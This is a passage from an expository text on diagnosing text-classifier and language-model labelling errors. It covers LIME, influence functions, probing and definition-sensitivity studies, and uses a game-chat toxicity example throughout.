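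A linear classifier like this one adds up a fixed contribution from each word. The search removes the largest contributions first, so the first explanation it finds is always as small as possible. This is not guaranteed when words interact. Martens and Provost tried a further search for smaller sets, but it shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations.

A document can also have several explanations. In a second test, a classifier mistook a message about organ donation for one from an atheism group. Removing "atheist" corrected the label, but so did removing "god" and "believe" together. An operator who sees only one explanation may therefore miss other words that mattered just as much.

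### Giving each word a weight

A minimal set doesn't show how much each word contributed. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup classifier, estimates this. It makes many copies of a text with random words deleted, gets the model's probability for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. If f is the original model and g the simple one, LIME looks for the g that minimises

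Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum is over the altered copies z. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original text, so g describes how the model behaves near that text rather than in general. LIME also limits the number of words that g may use, for instance to ten, so that people can read the result.

As a small example, the best linear fit to the four versions of the helicopter message in the table, counting each equally, gives "fucking" a weight of 0.26 and "kill" a weight of 0.19. The 0.26 is an average, because removing "fucking" lowers the probability by 0.23 when "kill" is present and by 0.29 when it isn't.

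The difference is small here but could be large in a model that reacts to "kill" only when "you" comes next. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that such a model may have no faithful linear explanation, and suggest reporting how well g fits the altered copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's results also carry some uncertainty.

To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used no more than ten words for any one product review, so they knew the correct explanation. LIME found more than 90% of these words on average. A simpler method, which removed one word after another until the label changed, did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect.

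They also tested whether people can recognise a shortcut when an explanation shows it to them. They trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photos chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. Then they showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning.

| | Before seeing explanations | After seeing explanations |
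|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations helped the students see that the classifier used snow and that it shouldn't. But a classifier that had learned to use snow through some accident of training could have produced the same explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues knew it was a specification error because they had chosen the photos.

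### Web pages with the wrong label

Martens and Provost tested their method on a real moderation problem. A firm that helps advertisers keep their ads off pornographic pages provided 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content. The labels came from several sources, including paid online workers. Martens and Provost trained a linear classifier on 90% of the pages, and it labelled 96.2% of the rest correctly.

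This linear classifier had 73,730 weights, one per word, which is too many to read through. Even the 2,000 words with the highest weights explained fewer than half of a sample of 100 pages that it had labelled adult. The explanations for single pages were much shorter, averaging about 15 words, although 16% of the pages had no explanation of 30 words or fewer.

Martens and Provost found an explanation for each of the 46 adult pages the classifier missed. For a missed page, the explanation consists of the words that outweighed the signs of adult content. On one page these were "watch" and "bikini". "Bikini" reasonably counts against adult content, since people don't usually rate swimwear sites as adult, but some pages mix swimwear with nudity. Martens and Provost suggest that the training set may have contained too few such pages. If that happened by chance in a small sample, the miss is a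 modelling error. If the firm's way of collecting pages tended to leave them out, the miss is better described as a specification error.

On another missed page, the classifier had counted an explicit sexual term as evidence against adult content. No user would want this, but the explanation doesn't show how it happened. The term may have appeared on a few harmless training pages by chance, or labellers may have wrongly marked pages that contained it. Martens and Provost recommend reviewing the labels of the training pages that contain such words.

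The pages that the classifier labelled adult but humans labelled non-adult fall into two groups. In one group, the explanations are full of sexual words. One explanation has 35 words, including "porn", "nudity", "hardcore" and "explicit". Martens and Provost conclude that the human label is probably wrong. If so, the classifier made no error on this page, and the firm should correct the label instead of the model. Another explanation in this group is less convincing because its words, which include "prostitution", "massage", "girls" and "bar", could also come from a news report. Someone would have to open the page to be sure.

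In the other group, the words have nothing to do with adult content. The classifier labelled one page "adult" because of two words, "searches" and "airline". The explanation for another page included "welcome", "domain" and, again, "searches" and "airline". Martens and Provost explain "welcome" by noting that the first page of an adult site often greets visitors and asks them to confirm their age. They don't explain "searches", which had one of the ten highest weights in the classifier. These pages seem to have the wrong label, but whether that is a modelling error or a specification error depends on what the training data contained.

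### Following one page back to the training data

The classifier labelled one of these pages, document 8, as adult because of the words "welcome", "searches", "jpg", "investments", "index", "fund" and "domain". Martens and Provost then looked for the most similar training page. That page was labelled "adult" and shared 44 of document 8's 57 words, including "mutual", "trading" and "vietnam".

This suggests the classifier was following its specification, since it had been trained on a very similar page with the same label. But it isn't clear why that page had the label, or whether the label was wrong. Martens and Provost think the page was probably a list of links to other sites, and they leave four possible causes open. The right-hand column of the table gives the diagnosis each would lead to.

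| Possible cause | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The labellers didn't look at the whole site | Specification error if the training page's label is wrong, but no model error if document 8 is the one with the wrong label |
| The adult content is in images | Irreducible error for a classifier that receives only text |
| The sites simply have the wrong labels | Specification error, if the wrong label is on the training page |
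| The classifier needs extra features to handle such pages | Modelling error, if the text contains the necessary information but counts of words leave it out |

"Searches" and "domain" also appear, alongside "nude" and "adult", in the explanation for a page that the classifier correctly labelled adult. Document 8 and its neighbour share words such as "sponsored", "listings" and "results", which are typical of parked domains, unused web addresses that show only advertising links. If many parked domains in the training set linked to adult sites, the classifier would have learned to treat the standard wording of such pages as a sign of adult content. This is only a guess, but the firm could test it by checking how often training pages with "searches" and no sexual words are labelled "adult".

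### Which training examples mattered

The page most similar to document 8 was one of about 23,000 training pages, so it may have had little effect on the classifier. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) measure a training example's effect more directly by estimating how a prediction would have changed without that example.

Suppose a training set contains ten copies of the helicopter message, eight labelled "toxic" and two labelled "harmless", and the model's probability matches the share of toxic labels, 0.80. Removing one toxic copy would lower the probability to 7/9, or 0.78. Removing one harmless copy would raise it to 8/9, or 0.89. Each harmless copy therefore has about four times as much influence as each toxic one.

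Retraining a real model once for every training example would take far too long, so Koh and Liang use an approximation from statistics. If L(x) is the model's penalty on the text to be explained, L(z) its penalty on a training example, and n the number of training examples, then removing z changes L(x) by about

(1/n) ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the penalty on z responds to small changes in the model's internal numbers, and so how much z contributed to adjusting them in training. The matrix H measures how sharply the penalty on the whole training set rises when those numbers move away from their trained values. In the example with ten copies, this method gives probabilities of 0.78 and 0.88, very close to the exact answers.

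The formula accounts for two things that similarity leaves out. An example has more influence if the model fits it badly, as with the two harmless copies, or if few other examples constrain the model's parameters in the same direction. Koh and Liang found that a similar-looking example with the same label can even count against a prediction. Some training images of a 7 made their classifier less confident about another handwritten 7.

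They checked the estimates against the results of retraining the model. The two agreed closely for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and had a correlation of 0.86 for a small neural network that did not meet the formula's assumptions.

One of Koh and Liang's demonstrations supplies all three premises, although it uses hospital records instead of text. A model had to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training set had 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who hadn't returned, and the model then made many mistakes about children. The problem wasn't obvious from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. Koh and Liang then estimated how much each of the roughly 20,000 training patients had influenced the prediction for one misclassified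 child. The four remaining children were the most influential, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. Their records were accurate, and the fault lay in the choice of patients, so this was a specification error in the broad sense of S.

Influence can also help find wrong labels. Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails used to train a spam filter, reversed 10% of the labels, and ranked the emails by how much each one influenced the filter's prediction for that same email. Checking the emails in this order would have uncovered the reversed labels faster than checking them at random or starting with the emails that had the highest penalties. A game's operator could use the same ranking to look for messages that annotators had misread.

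### Influence in language tasks

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to BERT. They trained it on 10,000 examples each for sentence sentiment classification and natural language inference. To test the influence estimates, they removed the 10% of training examples estimated to support a prediction most and retrained the model. Its confidence in the prediction fell by an average of 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for inference. Removing a random 10% lowered confidence by 1.7% for sentiment and hardly changed it for inference.

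Influential training examples can reveal a shortcut. In one test pair, the premise was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis was "The secretary encouraged the manager". BERT correctly answered "entailment", but the training pairs that most supported this answer had little to do with turning a passive sentence into an active one. They were mainly pairs whose two sentences shared many words, and in one pair both sentences were "Because you're having fun." BERT may therefore have reached the right answer through the word-overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues described. Highlighting words in the test pair would not have shown this, because overlap is a relation between two sentences.

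Han and colleagues warn that finding a shortcut in the influential examples doesn't prove that the model used it. In their results, the link between influence and word overlap was just as strong for test pairs that BERT labelled as not entailed, where it had evidently not followed the shortcut. The operator still needs to change the feature and measure the effect, as *UNMASK* does.

A specification error can also be hard to trace to any single training message. If annotators labelled thousands of messages under a rule against all swearing, no single message had much influence, and removing the most influential one would change almost nothing. The operator should look for what the most influential messages have in common, then count how annotators labelled all messages of that kind. Koh and Liang describe influence functions as a measure of small changes, and leave open how to estimate the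 effect of a whole group of examples.

### Newer ways of tracing a prediction

Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one graphics card to trace a single prediction to 10,000 training examples. Later methods are more accurate or need less computation. The most accurate is probably *MAGIC* (2025), which predicts what a model would output after retraining without a random part of its data. When that part is small, such as 1%, its predictions correlate with the real outputs at nearly 1, while the methods it was compared with are often below 0.4. It becomes less accurate when 20% of the data is removed, so it doesn't fully solve the problem of rules that affect thousands of labels.

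*Traceprop* (2026) reduces the computing required. Most methods have to go through the whole training set once or twice more after training, which often takes more computing than the fine-tuning did. Training computes a gradient for each example and then discards it, so *Traceprop* stores a compressed version of each gradient during training. An operator who plans to investigate errors later could prepare while training the classifier.

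For large language models, the calculation can still take too much computation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for retrieving training text similar to an output without estimating the effect of removing it. Users of such a system are in much the same position as Martens and Provost with document 8. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) instead adjusts the model in opposite directions, to make an output more likely and less likely, and compares how well the two versions fit each training text. The results agreed strongly with those from models retrained from scratch.

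The most influential examples are not always the best ones for repairing a model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that more training on them may not help the model, and that tracing is especially valuable for learning why they mattered.

None of this helps an operator who rents a classifier and can't see its training data. *Honey, Tell Me What's Wrong* (Chaffin and Delaunay, 2023) presents a method that needs no data. It generates texts that follow what the classifier has learned about each label, and these show which features the classifier associates with that label. If the texts generated for "toxic" were full of swearing at objects, the operator would know that the problem went beyond one message. But the texts describe M, and the operator would still have to ask the supplier about S.

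### Describing a group of errors

A single wrong label may be a fluke, so it is useful to know whether the classifier also mislabels similar texts. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) uses two language models to write descriptions of groups of errors. It first sorts labelled texts into clusters with similar meanings and picks out the clusters where the classifier makes more mistakes than usual. One language model then describes what the texts in a cluster have in common, and the other checks whether the description fits texts inside and outside the cluster. The first model revises the description, up to five times, until it fits more than 80% of the texts inside the cluster and less than 20% of those outside.

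One cluster of news stories included a judge's ruling on a law about blocking websites and a dispute over who should regulate internet phone calls. The cluster's final description was that its articles debate legal and regulatory issues in the internet and technology sectors. An editor can easily see why these stories are hard to sort into subjects such as business and technology.

In a study with 24 online workers, those who saw such descriptions correctly judged whether a new text belonged to an error group 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only examples. The study was small, and it tested whether people understood the groups, not whether they could find the causes of the errors.

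A description of this kind shows where a classifier fails but not what it used to make its predictions, so it doesn't provide the first premise. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) doesn't provide it either. It gives a language model a misclassified text with its right and wrong labels, and asks why the wrong label could be mistaken for the right one. The language model receives no information about the classifier's internal workings. Its answer may be a good guess, but another classifier could have made the same mistake for a different reason.

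Descriptions can still help diagnose errors by guiding a repair. In one experiment, Menon and Srivastava used them to find more examples in the unused part of the original dataset, kept the original labels and retrained the classifier. On two of the three datasets, this raised accuracy more than adding random examples did. Since the labelling rule hadn't changed, the improvement suggests that some errors came from having too few examples, and so were modelling errors. Choosing the examples the classifier was least sure about usually worked even better, so the descriptions are more valuable for understanding errors than for fixing them.

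### From evidence to diagnosis

The table below matches patterns of evidence to diagnoses, assuming that the explanation is faithful, the user's judgement is sound, and S includes the choice of training texts as well as their labels.

| What the label depended on | The user's judgement | What the training data or prompt shows | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fucking", in a message about a helicopter | Should not make the message toxic | Annotators marked most swearing at objects toxic, or the prompt forbids all swearing | Specification error |
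| "Fucking", in the same message | Should not make the message toxic | Annotators marked many such messages harmless | Modelling error |
| A rare word with no connection to the task | Should not matter | The word occurs a few times, always with the same label, but not in new data from the same source | Modelling error, through overfitting |
| Being a child, in the hospital records | Should not matter this much | The few children included are accurately recorded but not typical | Specification error, through the choice of examples |
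| "Porn" and "hardcore", on a page that a person marked non-adult | Good reasons for the label "adult" | Similar pages have the label "adult" | Probably no model error, because the human label is wrong |
| Words that fit either label | Reasonable, but not decisive | Nearly identical texts correctly have different labels, because of images or events outside the text | Irreducible error |
| "Searches" and "fund", on a finance page | Should not matter | A similar page has the label "adult", for unknown reasons | Undecided until someone inspects that page and others like it |
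| Unknown, because only a description of the error group is available | Can't yet be made | Not yet relevant | Undecided until an explanation shows what the model used |

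## Testing a diagnosis with internal evidence and changed instructions

An operator who rents a language model usually can't see its training data, so it is hard to find out what the specified process contains. But the operator can still experiment with the instructions. If they caused a wrong label, the right change to them should remove it. And if the operator can inspect the model's internal numbers, a probe can help show whether the model had the information it needed.

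### When a model could have done better

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained on code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. In an appendix, they give a criterion for spotting a model that does worse than it could. Suppose the model outputs B where the user would prefer A. They call it misaligned if two conditions hold:

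- The model is capable of outputting A instead.
- The model is capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

A model counts as having an ability if a better prompt, a little more training or a change to its internals can bring that ability out without adding it. The model also counts as having the ability if it succeeds at another task that requires it.

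To apply the criterion, Chen and colleagues wrote solutions with subtle bugs for 30 programming problems. A typical bug was a loop that stopped one step early. They then gave Codex new problems, preceded by three correct solutions, three buggy ones or none. Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

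A mismatch between S and I would explain this. Codex learned to continue files as GitHub files usually continue, and a file with some bugs probably has more further down, but the user wants correct code whatever came before. Inability doesn't explain it, because the same model did better on the same problems when the text before them was better. Larger models fit S more closely, which would also explain why the gap grew with model size, much as larger models repeated more popular misconceptions in *TruthfulQA*.

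But the criterion doesn't mention S, so meeting it can't prove a specification error. DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" was a modelling error, yet it probably meets both conditions. The model would probably get the right answer if the prompt made it spell the word out first, and it can presumably tell that the user wants a correct count.

Chen and colleagues consider a similar possibility for Codex, that buggy examples might make it perform worse because they are very unlike its training data. They think this unlikely, since GitHub contains plenty of bad code and they chose a common kind of bug. The second condition has less support, because they assumed without testing that a little training would teach Codex to recognise an instruction to write correct code.

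For a classifier, testing the first condition means checking whether the model can separate players who swear at helicopters from players who swear at each other. The test needs messages of both kinds, because any language model can output "not toxic", and will do so every time if the prompt demands it.

### Minimal prompts and full instructions

If a model can do a task but the prompt doesn't elicit that ability, a clearer prompt should help. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tested this on three tasks: classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST2), sorting news stories into four subjects (AG News) and answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU).

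For each task, they compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts. A minimal prompt is the film review followed only by a few words, such as "All in all, the film was". An instruction prompt is a request for the sentiment, with "negative" and "positive" as the only options. The models were LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion parameters), LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) and LLaMA-2 (13 billion), each before and after instruction tuning. All are small and old by current standards.

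Pecher and colleagues first let the models write freely and searched the output for exactly one of the labels. Before instruction tuning, LLaMA-3.1 gave the right label for 4.1% of the film reviews after minimal prompts and 72.7% after instruction prompts. For news, the figures were 3.5% and 50.8%. After a minimal prompt, a model often kept describing the film. That is a reasonable way to continue the text, so most of these failures look like specification errors.

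They also compared the probabilities of the label words, which always yields a label. The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten prompts, with the standard deviation across prompts in brackets.

| Model and task | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1, film reviews | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| LLaMA-3.1, exam questions | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| LLaMA-3.2, film reviews | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |
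| LLaMA-2, exam questions | 37.6% (12.3) | 41.6% (2.2) |
| LLaMA-2, news | 60.5% (7.6) | 49.4% (3.8) |
| LLaMA-2 after instruction tuning, news | 61.6% (3.8) | 70.4% (1.3) |

Before instruction tuning, all three models did worse on news with instructions than with minimal prompts. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 62.9% with instructions. It scored 65.9% even with the minimal prompts that led it to put the least probability on the labels, and averaged 75.0% with the other minimal prompts.

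Pecher and colleagues suspect that the dataset and the models are the cause. The instructions may also have contributed, because they labelled a class "technology" even though it also covers science, so no label would have fit a story about a fossil well. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, since the same ones helped LLaMA-2 once it had been instruction-tuned.

The label probabilities are also informative. LLaMA-3.1 gave the four news labels a total probability of about 0.32 after instruction prompts, but only about 0.0006 after minimal prompts, so tiny differences decided the label. Synonyms that compete with the labels can have a similar effect. Among prompts of the same type, those that led the model to put more probability on the labels gave higher accuracy in every comparison. The correlation between this probability and accuracy was 0.76 for LLaMA-3.1 but only 0.34 for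 LLaMA-2.

Yet the instructions made the news labels nearly 600 times as probable and the answers less accurate. As Wiegreffe and colleagues found with lists of options, a prompt can make clear which words are allowed without helping the model choose the right one.

Adding two labelled examples per class was usually the most effective remedy. It raised LLaMA-2's accuracy on news from 60.5% to 76.8% with minimal prompts, but LLaMA-3.2's accuracy on film reviews fell from 82.6% to 56.6%.

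### Looking inside the layers

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers, the activations, into another. Pecher and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on the activations of every layer to see which layers contained the information needed for the right label.

The type of prompt made little difference to probes of the middle layers, which were highly accurate with either type. Adding examples to the prompt improved them only slightly. Accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell, almost to chance in the last layers. Instructions clearly helped the middle-layer probes only for LLaMA-3.1 on exam questions. Pecher and colleagues conclude that an underspecified prompt barely affects a model's internal representations until the final layers, where the model turns them into an answer.

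*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern for true and false statements. Probes could separate them in the early to middle layers but not in the later ones, so a false answer doesn't always mean the model lacked the information to recognise it as false.

The middle-layer result is good evidence that the models had the necessary information. The fall in the last layers is harder to interpret. A language model computes its word probabilities from the last layer's activations in a nearly linear step. If those probabilities pick the right label for 85% of film reviews, the last layer must still contain the information in a form that a good linear probe could read. A probe that scores near chance has probably failed to find it.

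A failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks information. LLaMA-2's probes stayed around chance on exam questions, but with instruction prompts the model answered 41.6% correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing.

### What a successful probe means

A successful probe can also mislead, because it may have learned the task from its own training labels instead of detecting an answer already in the model's internal representations.

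Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary the same random tag wherever it appeared, and trained probes to predict those tags. ELMo can't have learned the tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them.

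A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The complex probe could have memorised much of the real task, even though the two seem equally good at it. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the complex one.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second. Pecher and colleagues used linear probes, the safer choice, but compared layers by accuracy alone.

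Suppose the operator trains a probe to detect whether a curse is aimed at a person. As a control, the operator could assign a random label to each thing that players curse, so that "helicopter" is always 1 and "tower" is always 0. If the probe learns these labels just as well, its success on the original task is only weak evidence about what the model represents.

A probe may also rely on something that is only correlated with the property it is supposed to detect. In game chat, for example, a probe for human targets might only be detecting the word "you". *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment with artificial text in which the activations didn't contain the concept. The probe scored about 50%, as it should, when the concept was unrelated to the model's main task, but its accuracy rose as the two became more correlated in the data.

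The information may also be obvious enough from the text that a probe could find it in any model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes such public information from information specific to one model's internal state. The operator can check this by training the same kind of probe on another model's activations. If that probe works equally well, the original result is evidence more about the messages than about the model.

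Even if the activations do contain the information, the model may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments that altered activations to test this. Some of the properties that probes found affected the model's output and others didn't. One such method, from *Amnesic Probing* (2020), removes a property from the activations and measures how the model's performance changes. If removing all information about human targets left the helicopter message's probability of being toxic at 0.83, the model wasn't using that information to classify the message.

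Unused information is consistent with either kind of error. A model that had perfectly learned a rule against all swearing would not need the target of a curse, and a model trained on the operator's own rule might have failed to connect the target with the label. A probe can make inability a less likely explanation, but the operator still has to find out what S is.

### Comparing the model's concept with the definition

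Casanova and colleagues tried to measure the concept a model has before it reads a prompt. They asked nine language models to describe in their own words what content counts as toxic, hateful or offensive, then compared each description with a dataset's own definition.

The comparison uses sentence encoders, programs that turn a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. If d is the vector for the model's description and t the vector for the dataset's definition, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

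similarity = (d · t) / (‖d‖ ‖t‖)

Casanova and colleagues averaged this over six encoders and called the result Definition-Specific Familiarity (DSF). They then checked whether DSF predicted accuracy when the prompt named the concept but didn't define it.

Across 54 pairs of a model and a dataset, the correlation between DSF and accuracy was 0.74. Much of this came from differences between the datasets. For example, one collection of forum comments had both the lowest DSF and the lowest accuracy. After controlling for the dataset, the correlation was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), so on the same dataset, models whose descriptions were closer to the definition tended to label more accurately. DSF accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Three measures of how well models could reproduce the dataset's texts from memory had no such positive relationship with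 accuracy.

This evidence is correlational. A more capable model might both write a better description and choose better labels, without one causing the other. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that a causal claim would require changing a model's concept while keeping everything else fixed. DSF also depends on a model's account of its own concept, which may not match the concept it applies.

### How many errors a new prompt corrects

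Casanova and colleagues next tried other prompts on the cases that models got wrong when given no definition or examples. These prompts corrected 34.8% of the errors, ranging from 27.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2% for Mistral-Small-24B. Larger models were not consistently easier to correct.

The 34.8% also includes results from prompts that contained another dataset's definition, so it does not purely measure the effect of better prompts. A separate experiment gave the models a few labelled examples, then the dataset's own definition, then a request to reconsider. The share of sampled errors corrected rose from 7.5% after the first step to 16.3% after the second and 18.7% after the third. The models could see their earlier answers, which may have encouraged repetition. On two other tasks, detecting irony and detecting subjective sentences, examples alone corrected 45.0% of errors.

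The errors models made with high confidence were the most persistent. New prompts corrected 51.8% of errors with a stated confidence between 60 and 70 out of 100, but only 20.8% of those above 90. They also corrected few errors at the lowest confidence levels. Many of the texts at those levels were scraps of game chat such as "noob" or "bot", whose toxicity depends on the surrounding conversation, which was missing. These look like irreducible errors, which rewriting the prompt won't reliably fix.

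When there are only two labels, changing a wrong label always makes it right. A prompt that only made a model answer "toxic" less often would therefore correct false alarms even if the model had not learned the rule. For this reason, Casanova and colleagues also counted how many correct labels became wrong. When they gave Mistral-Small-24B a definition of hate speech from Twitter, it corrected 73.7% of its errors but made 21.0% of its correct labels wrong. Models had usually been right before, so the 21.0% is a share of many more texts than the 73.7%.

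### Swapping the definitions

The prompts with another dataset's definition tested whether a model always applied its own concept. If it did, changing the definition should make no difference. The table shows the results, with definitions ordered roughly from narrow to broad. The second column shows how far the share of texts with the positive label, such as "toxic" or "hateful", was too low or too high.

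| Definition in the prompt | Shift in positive labels (points) | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | reference | 82.0% | 88.1 |
| Hate speech, from Fox News comments | −7.2 | 82.6% | 90.6 |
| Hate speech, from Twitter | −12.1 | 78.5% | 88.1 |
| Toxicity in games, from GameTox | +0.5 | 79.6% | 86.5 |
| Offensive language, from OLID | +5.1 | 81.9% | 89.1 |
| General toxicity, from Perspective API | +8.8 | 81.1% | 85.0 |
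| Toxicity in games, from *CONDA* | +13.1 | 76.4% | 88.5 |

The definitions changed the models' labels but hardly changed their confidence. Narrow definitions, which require an attack on someone's identity, led to too few positive labels, and the broadest led to too many. Confidence averaged 87.0 with no definition and stayed between 85.0 and 90.6 with the wrong ones. Stated confidence can at best reflect how well a label fits the instructions, so it is no use for detecting a specification error.

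A wrong definition, the one from Fox News, had the highest average accuracy. One possible reason is that the averages cover different datasets, and the one for this definition leaves out the Fox News comments, which were among the hardest to label. Another, which Casanova and colleagues suggest, is that some datasets' labels may fit a different definition better than the one their creators wrote down.

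### Why an error may persist

An error that remains after the prompt is improved can have several causes, which need different repairs. The model may be unable to make the distinction. It may be able to make the distinction but apply a fixed concept of its own instead. Or the model may be right and the labels wrong, because the annotators didn't follow their stated definition.

If a model keeps labelling the helicopter message toxic after the operator has explained the rule, and it also can't identify what the player is cursing, it probably can't understand the message. If it correctly identifies the helicopter but still labels the message toxic, it more likely has a fixed concept of toxicity that the explanation didn't change. If the disputed labels come from a dataset, people can relabel the same messages using only the written definition. If they agree with the model, the dataset needs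 correcting.

The definition may also be incomplete. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) points out that even annotators who apply the rules perfectly will give wrong labels if the rules leave something out. A language model makes this easier to miss, because it will produce plausible labels for a badly defined category without flagging the problem.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested whether models have fixed concepts by attaching definitions to the wrong labels. For news reports of protests, for example, the definition of a march might appear under the label "rally". A model that follows the definitions should label marches as rallies, while one that relies on the labels' usual meanings will still call them marches.

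Mistral-7B followed the reassigned definitions for 10.8% of the protest reports and kept to the original labels for 55.8%. With 49 categories of political policy, the figures were 3.2% and 30.3%. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, they were 12.9% and 20.9%, and about 65% of the answers matched neither. For the Pakistan reports, confusion seems a better explanation of the model's failure to follow the new definitions than a fixed concept of each label.

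Training Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the original labels made them more likely to keep to those labels on all three datasets, by between 4.6 and 29.4 points. Only Llama on the policy texts became reliably better at following reassigned definitions, and only by 2 points. But ordinary accuracy rose, so an operator looking only at it might have thought the models were following the definitions better. Mishra and colleagues point out that they tested changed label names, not changed boundaries between categories. Asking a model to call a march a rally is also a stranger request than asking it to allow players to swear at a helicopter.

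Newer and larger models do respond to competing definitions. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 label the same texts under different definitions of concepts such as protest, terrorism and hate speech. They also reworded some definitions without changing the rules, to measure the share of labels that change because of wording alone. They call this share the paraphrase floor.

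Changing the definition always changed more labels than rewording it, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0. Depending on the concept and the model, a new definition changed 2.9–61.0% of labels and a rewording changed 1.4–22.2%. The 61.0% is misleading because it comes from Claude Sonnet 5 on fake news, where the model gave nearly every text the same label under most of the prompts.

A changed label doesn't show that the model applied the new rule correctly. As a more basic check of comprehension, Mamaev and colleagues asked the models questions about each definition without giving them a text to label. On protest and assassination, each model answered 48 or 49 of 50 questions correctly. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposes a simpler check, in which the model receives one of the definitions word for word and must name its label. Three small models did well on it. A model that fails such checks is unlikely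 to follow the definition when it labels real messages.

### Requirements that nobody stated

An operator might try to avoid these problems by writing every rule into the prompt. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to requirements that a prompt leaves out, and what happens when a prompt includes nearly every requirement. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions.

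In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements, such as starting with a summary. They did worst on requirements that apply only in certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather, and met these as reliably in only 22.9% of cases. An exception for swearing at objects also applies only in certain conditions, so the operator should probably state it.

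On average, models met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, performance also dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. A moderation prompt that works only because the model happens to apply the operator's unstated rule could therefore stop working after an update.

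But stating every requirement in the prompt made models follow them less reliably. On average, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements in one prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Some requirements conflicted, but models also failed to meet many that had no obvious conflict. Judged against the prompt's wording, these failures are modelling errors, so an operator who adds rules to remove specification errors may introduce modelling errors.

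Two methods that tested requirements one by one did better, raising the share of requirements that models met by 4.8% on average. One of them searched for the best subset to state and left out about half, mostly ones that the model would have met anyway. The advice to test each rule separately probably carries over to moderation, but the exact figures may not, because the tasks involved writing rather than classification and the models are no longer current.

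### Testing the helicopter message

The operator can combine these methods to test the prompted moderation model. The test needs more than one message, because a single message's label might change by chance.

1. Collect 40 messages, 20 in which players swear at objects and 20 in which they use the same words against other players. People who know the game should label them by the operator's rule without seeing the model's labels. Leave out any message that they can't decide from the text alone.
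2. Run the original prompt, then reword it without changing the rule. The number of labels that change is the paraphrase floor.
3. Ask the model what each curse is aimed at, without using the word "toxic".
4. Return to the original prompt and add one sentence, which says that swearing at things in the game is not toxic unless the message also insults a player.
5. Keep that sentence but replace the label "toxic" with a neutral name such as "category 1".

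The table shows invented results for four models. All four label the helicopter message toxic under the original prompt.

| Result | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object messages labelled toxic, original prompt (of 20) | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| The same, after rewording | 16 | 17 | 6 | 16 |
| The same, with the exception added | 2 | 16 | 5 | 15 |
| The same, with the exception and a neutral label | 2 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
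| Player messages labelled toxic, with the exception (of 20) | 19 | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Targets named correctly (of 40) | 38 | 38 | 37 | 19 |

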